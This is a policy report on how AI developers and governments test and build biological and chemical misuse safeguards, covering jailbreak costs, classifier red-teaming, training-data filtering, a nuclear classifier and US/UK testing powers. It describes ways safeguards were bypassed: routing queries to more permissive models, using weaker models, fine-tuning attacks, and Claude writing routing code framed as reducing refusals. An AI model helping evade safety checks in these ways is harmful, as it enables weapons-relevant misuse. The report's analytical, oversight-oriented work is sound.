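*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, including chemistry and biology, cost $58 to develop.

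These prices assume an attacker who relies on the toolkit and makes little effort. On some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from the test, so its failure to break two models doesn't prove that nobody can. But the large contrast with the other two models supports UK AISI's view that the developer's effort matters more than the model's general ability. It also means that a repair to Claude or ChatGPT gives limited protection if an attacker can switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

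Anthropic can now do more of the testing itself. In October 2026 it compared its own automated system with the best human entries in bounty programmes for its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions and three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 pairings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the automated system won 23 and tied one, and took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programmes.

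If that result holds up, Anthropic may need outside testers less than it did in 2025 to find familiar kinds of weaknesses. But it compared its system with bounty hunters, not with a government team that had inside access and biological expertise. It also judged the results itself, so outside testers would still be useful for checking its conclusions.

### What the filters stop in practice

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the scientists' names and countries. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, and it did not credit UK AISI or CAISI with any of the blocks.

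| Research | What the classifiers did | How Claude or another model was used |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | A platform sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | The researcher used two weaker Claude models for several weeks |
| How certain poxviruses evade immunity | Did not block the work | Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
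| Designing molecules based on venoms | Left the work largely unimpeded | Claude helped to build a catalogue and a design tool |
| Redesigning toxins | Left the work largely unimpeded | Claude helped with several projects and progress reports |

In the first case, the classifier's block also prompted an investigation. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and disguised their location because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

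The operator was back within days and improved the mechanism that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code after the operator described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A biology classifier is poorly suited to catching such requests because they look like ordinary software work. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers or similar outputs, which described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms.

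The bird flu case is better evidence that the filters reduced the help available. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models, but Anthropic judged that the models had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and some help planning studies. Anthropic estimated that a more capable model would have helped substantially more, but nobody ran the same project on a stronger model to check.

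In one case, a group sent its difficult questions to another company, and in the other, a researcher used older models with weaker safeguards. Neither case depended on a universal jailbreak. The 2025 tests had concentrated on whether someone could break through the filters, so even fixing every weakness they found would not have closed these routes. But people may have chosen them because the filters on the stronger models had become difficult to break.

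The classifier let the toxin and venom projects through largely by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons capable of causing a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The poxvirus application was also ambiguous, since it focused on weakening a virus but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. A stricter classifier would have stopped more of this work, along with a lot of legitimate medical research.

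The five cases cannot show how often the filters succeed, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and can't count misuse it never detected. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify a scientist's intentions and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Verification would let legitimate researchers do work that a strict filter blocks. The safeguard would then depend partly on identity checks, but the people in these cases had already got around Anthropic's controls on who could use Claude.

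## Has any government body built a safeguard itself?

UK AISI and CAISI helped repair safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had built. In two projects announced in August 2025, government bodies also helped build safeguards. UK AISI worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on removing text about biological threats from a model's training data. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons worked with Anthropic on a classifier that the company then used on conversations with Claude. The project with EleutherAI produced research models that nobody uses as a product, and the classifier does not cover biology or chemistry.

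### Training a model without the dangerous text

Language models learn some dangerous biology from the huge collections of text they are trained on. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can recover it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on text of their choice. Attackers could undo earlier protections in several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without the dangerous text would resist fine-tuning for longer.

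They needed a filter cheap enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents, so they built it in two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms went on to the next stage. About 92% of documents did not, and stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

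Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list of terms had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used in the last phase. Using the classifier in the last phase cut the second figure to 5.0%. The classifier had labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless, so the strictest filter removed a good deal of ordinary science. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

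For biology, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers will score 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

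### How long did the protection last?

To measure resistance to retraining, the researchers attacked their own models. They fine-tuned each one twice through the documents that had supplied the list of terms, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models regained some knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit-breaking, a leading technique that developers apply after training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful material.

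| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning plus a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails |

The 10,000-step attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. It took around 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They thought good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to create, but nobody knows how good an attacker's text would have to be.

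Stephen Casper, who led UK AISI's part of the work, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the paper's findings, which show that fine-tuning restored some of the knowledge.

The third row of the table may matter more now than it did in 2025. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the summary was in the prompt. At the time this seemed a modest problem, because a person who could find the paper could also read it. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author from EleutherAI, has since written that he had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, and that his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering (O'Brien, 2026). AI agents now help him a great deal in a field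 he already knows, which suggests that they can help a lot even when someone has the relevant papers.

The experiment also made filtering easier than it would be for a developer. O'Brien and colleagues took their list of terms from a collection from the same project as the test questions, so they knew exactly what to remove. A developer would have to decide which biology is too dangerous to teach, a question the researchers did not address. They also did not test chemistry, and their models handled only text and were weaker than other open-weight models of the same size.

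### Has any developer adopted the method?

EleutherAI released 18 of the models for research. UK AISI's contribution was large, since seven of the ten authors listed it as an affiliation, but its main job was still testing, even in this, its most constructive project. EleutherAI's staff had the original idea and led the filtering and training, while Casper led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards.

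Some developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight model gpt-oss, reported filtering their training data at about the same time, so they cannot have been following *Deep Ignorance*. None published its method, how much text it removed or how it had checked the effect. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey with several UK AISI co-authors, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that the filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but developers' documents often omit those that would explain why results differ.

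In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that open-weight developers were "only now barely investing" in filtering, and worried that companies treated it as a complete solution. The discussion under his post mentions that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, claimed to have filtered its data, but the news report cited there was about hacking, not biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists shared filters for weapons-related text as something to work on. There is therefore no confirmed case of a developer using the *Deep Ignorance* filter in a product.

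Filtering is more common in specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, which work with genetic and protein sequences, left viral data out of the models' training. They did this before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Filtering seems to offer less protection in these biological models. Maiwald's team found it easy to undo, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had also warned policymakers about its limits when attackers can fine-tune a model.

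Filtering has had more influence on research. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when it removes a whole field of science, less well on narrow topics, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main point of comparison and examines whether developers could do better by keeping the dangerous text and using it to make a model harder to retrain. If this works, UK AISI will have indirectly helped create a safeguard by setting a standard for others to beat.

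### A classifier built around secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, also started with testing. In April 2024 its staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment because, when the correct answer to a question is classified, a wrong answer can be as hard to discuss in public as the right one.

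After a year the two sides started to build something. NNSA could not tell Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got round both problems:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with the company.
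2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples that NNSA had supplied.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

The agency therefore contributed knowledge that Anthropic could not have got elsewhere and judged the result, while Anthropic did the engineering. Of the projects considered here, this is the clearest example of a government body jointly building a safeguard that reached users. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the safeguard's launch on 21 August.

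In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right about 96.2% of prompts overall. Since every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, these figures also reveal the make-up of the test:

share of concerning prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

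Even with a much lower false-positive rate, most flags could be mistaken, because very few people who ask about nuclear physics are building a bomb. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 nuclear conversations is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 90% of its flags would be mistaken.

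Anthropic saw false alarms once the classifier was in use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

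Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored part of Claude's traffic. The company also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

### Would the same approach work for biology?

Anthropic thinks governments and companies could repeat the process in other areas of national security. For biological and chemical weapons, the list of warning signs is the part most worth copying. Officials who know where past weapons programmes got stuck could describe what a worrying conversation looks like without explaining the science behind it.

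But a government has less of an advantage in biology. States have kept the design of nuclear weapons secret for decades, whereas much of what a biological attacker would want is in ordinary scientific journals. There are also far more harmless questions, since people in medicine, farming and teaching all ask about pathogens and toxins. The first classifier for Claude Fable 5 was too broad, which shows how quickly false alarms become the main drawback.

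The closest biological parallel is UK AISI and CAISI's testing of developers' own classifiers. NNSA's role differed because it defined what the classifier should look for before anyone built it.

### Guidance on paper

Governments can also influence safeguards by publishing guidance for developers. US AISI issued a draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second draft with more on chemical and biological misuse in January 2025. Under the guide, developers should predict how people might misuse a model, plan for that, protect the model from theft and measure the risk. They should then reduce the risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and tell the public enough to judge the result.

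UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, from February 2025, focuses on whether safeguards work. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence, plans further checks after release, and then argues that the evidence is good enough. For example, a company might aim to stop a novice from getting step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus. It would list its refusal training, classifiers and account bans, report how long expert testers took to get past them, and say which findings would make it test again.

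This fills a gap in the joint tests of 2024, which had no pass mark. However, the developer sets the mark, so a company could follow every step of the British principles and still set it too low.

Neither document is binding, and it is difficult to tell how much effect either has had. Anthropic had set risk thresholds for its models before the first American draft came out, so some of the advice describes what leading companies were already doing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their repairs in 2025 lacked before-and-after figures, the kind of evidence that developers should collect under the British principles. Outside experts engaged with the American draft, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which submitted comments on the second version in March 2025.

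The guidance may be most useful for developers of open-weight models, who have fewer established practices to follow. Casper and colleagues say a 2025 overview by UK AISI covers all five types of safeguard in their own survey: filtering training data, making models resistant to tampering, testing them after tampering, releasing them in stages and tracking their use. The list excludes filters on a model's input and output because users can switch them off.

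### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In late October 2026 the UK government announced a body that might sound as though it will build biological safeguards for AI models. The chancellor, John Healey, promised £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Of this, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for biological surveillance and for treatments and other countermeasures against priority pathogens.

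The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* appears to reprint the government's description of the lab. The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These are defences against disease from any source. They could limit the harm if someone used an AI model to make a pathogen, but they would not stop the model from helping.

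Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the lab had a second objective, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's text says more vaguely that the research will strengthen resilience to many biological risks, including those that advances in AI make possible. The initial tasks don't include testing language models or building filters for them.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from UK AISI. The government compares the two only in their ability to attract technical staff and work with some autonomy. The text names the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as parts of the wider initiative, and the medicines regulator as a partner, but doesn't explain how the lab would work with UK AISI. That leaves a gap, because UK AISI knows which models give dangerous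 help and the lab will know which diseases the country is least prepared for.

UK AISI received an extra £120 million in the same package. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw a pattern in the announcements, with the government setting up institutions outside its existing departments to study, monitor and use AI.

The lab is at a very early stage and has no results to assess. The government said it would give details of a scientific advisory committee "in due course", and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that more information on the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

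### Does the companies' support compromise it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution. UK AISI also tests both companies' models, so it is reasonable to ask whether the government is becoming dependent on firms it should be examining.

The lab depends on the companies less than the headline figure implies. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer text, OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of this pays salaries or buys laboratory equipment. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, because the companies set the prices. The public money will pay for most of what makes the lab an independent organisation.

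There is also a practical argument for accepting the credits. Researchers who want to design vaccines with the best models can get access from only a few companies, and the lab would have to deal with the same companies if it paid full price. OpenAI had supported the Los Alamos study on similar terms.

The conflict of interest depends mainly on what the lab does. If it uses Claude to look for outbreaks, Anthropic has little reason to want a misleading result. But a team that works with these models on pathogens every day could well find that one gives dangerous help, and would then have to report on a supplier whose credits it relies on. UK AISI is in a better position because its new £120 million is public money, although it too depends on developers to give it access voluntarily.

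Close personal ties add to the concern. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. This does not show that anyone acted improperly, but it increases the need for clear rules. The government could answer much of the objection by publishing the terms of the companies' support, including whether they can withdraw credits after an unwelcome finding and whether they see research before publication.

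## Could a government insist on a test, or hold back a release?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a developer submit a model for chemical or biological testing, and neither can stop a release. They test models because developers let them. Other parts of the US government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers against Claude Fable 5 because of concerns about hacking, and the model went offline for almost three weeks. No government test or order is publicly known to have delayed, limited or stopped a release on chemical or biological grounds.

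Five US documents set the terms between 2023 and 2026.

| Date | Document | Chemical and biological testing | Legal duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Energy Department to build test tools | Report their own test results, until January 2025 |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | US AISI to get access to major new models | None |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum | US AISI to test models, agencies to plan classified tests | None |
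| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned | None |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies to monitor these risks themselves | None |

### Access by agreement

In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed before the end of the year. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing. A company that withdrew from such an agreement would not be breaking the law.

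UK AISI has even less formal authority. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, so it has no statutory right to see a model, and its move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 did not give it one. Its access depends on developers finding its work useful. So far they have, including American companies that have no obligation to the British government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI was among the teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

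### The orders of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Department of Energy to build tools to test whether AI models could produce biological, chemical, nuclear or other threats. It directed NIST to write guidance for developers. In a July 2024 progress report on the order, the White House (2024) listed US AISI's guidelines on preventing misuse.

The order also put one duty on developers, which was to report on their largest models, including the results of their own safety tests. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials could therefore demand results that a company already had, but they could not insist on running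 tests themselves.

The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was more specific about testing. It made US AISI the industry's main contact for voluntary tests and gave it six months to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover, among other things, whether a model could speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI were to plan classified tests of the same abilities, and the Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. But meeting the six-month target depended on companies' cooperation. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

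### What survived the change of administration

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. He also told his national security adviser to review Biden's security memoranda.

Most of the testing work continued. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear agency and Anthropic announced their classifier that August. The agreements of May 2026 allow tests in classified environments, which the 2024 memorandum had called for. In June 2026 Anthropic described nearly two years of pre-release testing with US government partners, starting around the time of the first agreements.

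When the administration changed, the government therefore lost a right to information more than it lost access. That loss would matter most if a developer refused to cooperate, because officials could no longer require the developer to report even its own results.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own on frontier models. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process with three steps:

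1. Security agencies design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

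The 30 days therefore end at this early, limited release, and the public release may come later. The order also rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order does not mention chemistry or biology. A new model that could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, but was no better at hacking than existing models, would fall below the threshold. The order would then give the government no reason to ask for it. CAISI could still test the model under its separate agreements, but NIST, its parent agency, has only a consulting role in the new process.

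An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. He also said the order was meant for models with a real jump in cyber capability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, not for every new version.

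If the government ever extended the process to biology, the 30-day period would limit the kind of test it could run. Question sets and agent tasks would fit easily, but the Active Site trial gave its novices eight weeks in the laboratory, which would have fitted only into the 90-day period. Testers would have to run such trials on earlier models and use quicker tests to judge the new one, much as the Los Alamos researchers proposed.

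### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, released to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either version, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

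Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight, since several weaker models found the same flaws and every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards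 and, according to Anthropic, its researchers considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This account is Anthropic's, and the company had a commercial reason to play down the flaw. It also wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have little to check the account against. But it is clear enough that the government restricted a model, the developer strengthened a safeguard, and the restriction then ended. In effect, the government required a safeguard, though against hacking rather than chemical or biological misuse.

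Officials could probably use the same power on biological grounds, since the Commerce Department has long controlled exports of dangerous pathogens and the ingredients of chemical weapons. But it is a crude tool for this purpose. The directive did not restrict American citizens, and it removed Fable 5 from the market only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A developer that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to make a weapon.

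*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. It promised this access for models that are a real advance in any area relevant to national security, which is broad enough to include chemical and biological weapons. The June order leaves those weapons out.

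### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the details of its voluntary process by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) described it in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a framework for testing hacking capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

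In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, but there is no sign that it has done so.

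Publishing the names of the companies that took part in a test would not help an attacker, even if the test has to stay secret. If the names stay secret too, a developer could refuse a test without the public knowing.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a different problem. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would use up part of an already short period, although Liu considers this manageable.

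### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

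Unlike the June order, the Accord covers chemical and biological risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board oversees both.

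None of the four layers is a government test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. One company's biology audit could therefore consist of multiple-choice questions, while another company's auditor could spend weeks attacking the classifiers, and both audits would comply with the Accord.

At a meeting late in 2026, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. In its account of the meeting, the White House emphasised stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Reuters' report does not mention chemistry or biology.

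The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law might put some pressure on companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. The FTC might act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, but only after the release, and it has no particular expertise in pathogens.

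CAISSI, as CAISI was by then called, gained no powers from any of this. It had no permanent director in November, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring it money and attention. The center has since worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these deal with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, so they add little on chemical or biological misuse.

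### Should testing be compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary testing is the depth of access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes in 2025. A law can make a company hand over a model, but making its staff explain where they think the safeguards are weak is much harder. A company that expects a penalty also has a reason to let its lawyers answer testers' questions. Voluntary arrangements are also quick to change, whereas a test written into law could be out of date within a year.

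The case for compulsion starts from the fact that a developer can refuse a voluntary test, offer a weaker form of access, or cooperate fully and then ignore the result. The Congressional Research Service warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to identify the risks. The criteria are already too narrow for chemical and biological weapons, because the order does not cover them.

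No leading American developer is known to have refused a chemical or biological test outright. That is some evidence that the voluntary system works, but it is weaker than it looks, because companies need not reveal whether they took part and the tests have rarely threatened a launch. If testers found a serious biological danger a week before an expensive release, the developer would have more reason not to cooperate.

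Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

In its protest against the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic wrote that it wants the US government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It thought the directive met none of those conditions. Anthropic would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that keeps rivals out. That risk is a reason to be careful about what a law requires, since a large developer can afford a long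 list of tests more easily than a small one.

Congress has several proposals before it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and the FRONTIER Act includes independent evaluation by third parties.

A law that set only minimum requirements would resolve much of the disagreement. It could require developers of the most capable models to give testers access before release and to reply in writing to serious findings, and leave anything further voluntary. Developers would still have reason to offer more, because they get free expert help in finding faults. The drawback is that a fixed waiting period would delay some harmless models, and a government could be tempted to extend it.

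Such a law would do little about foreign open-weight models. CAISI tested Chinese ones without needing anyone's permission, but it could not have held back their release.

The present system is less voluntary for American companies than its documents suggest. Since June 2026 every developer has known that the government can restrict a model within days of launch, without having to publish its evidence. Companies therefore have a strong reason to accept a test when officials ask, but they know much less about what result would be acceptable, particularly in biology, where the government has published no threshold.

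## Did government results decide when developers switched on biological safeguards?

Judging by the developers' own documents, government results probably did not decide when they switched on biological safeguards. Anthropic chose to apply safeguards to its next leading model before it knew whether the model would need them. It then justified the release of Claude Opus 4 with biology tests that it had run with private firms and non-profits. OpenAI left the government tests out of its system card for o1. In chemistry, though, Anthropic relied on the British and American institutes instead of running its own tests. Developers also received confidential government findings before release, and those may have influenced their decisions more than the companies have made public.

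### What developers reported at each release

| Model | Decision on biological safeguards | Evidence the developer gave | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Kept the protections of earlier models | Its own risk tests | US AISI and UK AISI tested the model, but OpenAI left their results out |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added stronger protections as a precaution | A planning trial and other tests, with help from Deloitte, SecureBio and others | Both institutes tested the model. Anthropic gave no findings but used their analysis of chemical risk |
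| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution | Caution, not proof that it had reached that level | UK AISI attacked its biological safeguards, and OpenAI repaired faults |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Kept the protections of Opus 4.8 | A comparison with Mythos 5 | Anthropic named UK AISI for tests of hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Widened refusals for users flagged as high risk | Its own attacks on the model's refusals | UK AISI had attacked OpenAI's earlier biological safeguards in 2025 |

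OpenAI (2024) wrote in o1's system card that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published their own report 13 days later, so OpenAI may have left them to announce the results. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. o1 kept the refusal training of earlier models and the moderation models that caught the most extreme content.

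OpenAI ran its own risk tests on a near-final version of o1. It judged that the results still applied at release because later training had brought only small improvements, such as following formats more reliably. The institutes had noticed formatting mistakes in the version they received, so their feedback may have prompted some of these improvements. If so, the feedback made o1 more useful but did not strengthen its safeguards.

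UK AISI had been attacking prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards for about two months when the company released ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI must therefore have started building those safeguards before the attacks began. The institute's reports improved the safeguards, but they are weak evidence about the "High" classification, which concerns what a model can do. CAISI is more likely to have influenced the classification, since it had been testing the biological capability of OpenAI's models for about a year by then. Neither side has published what it found.

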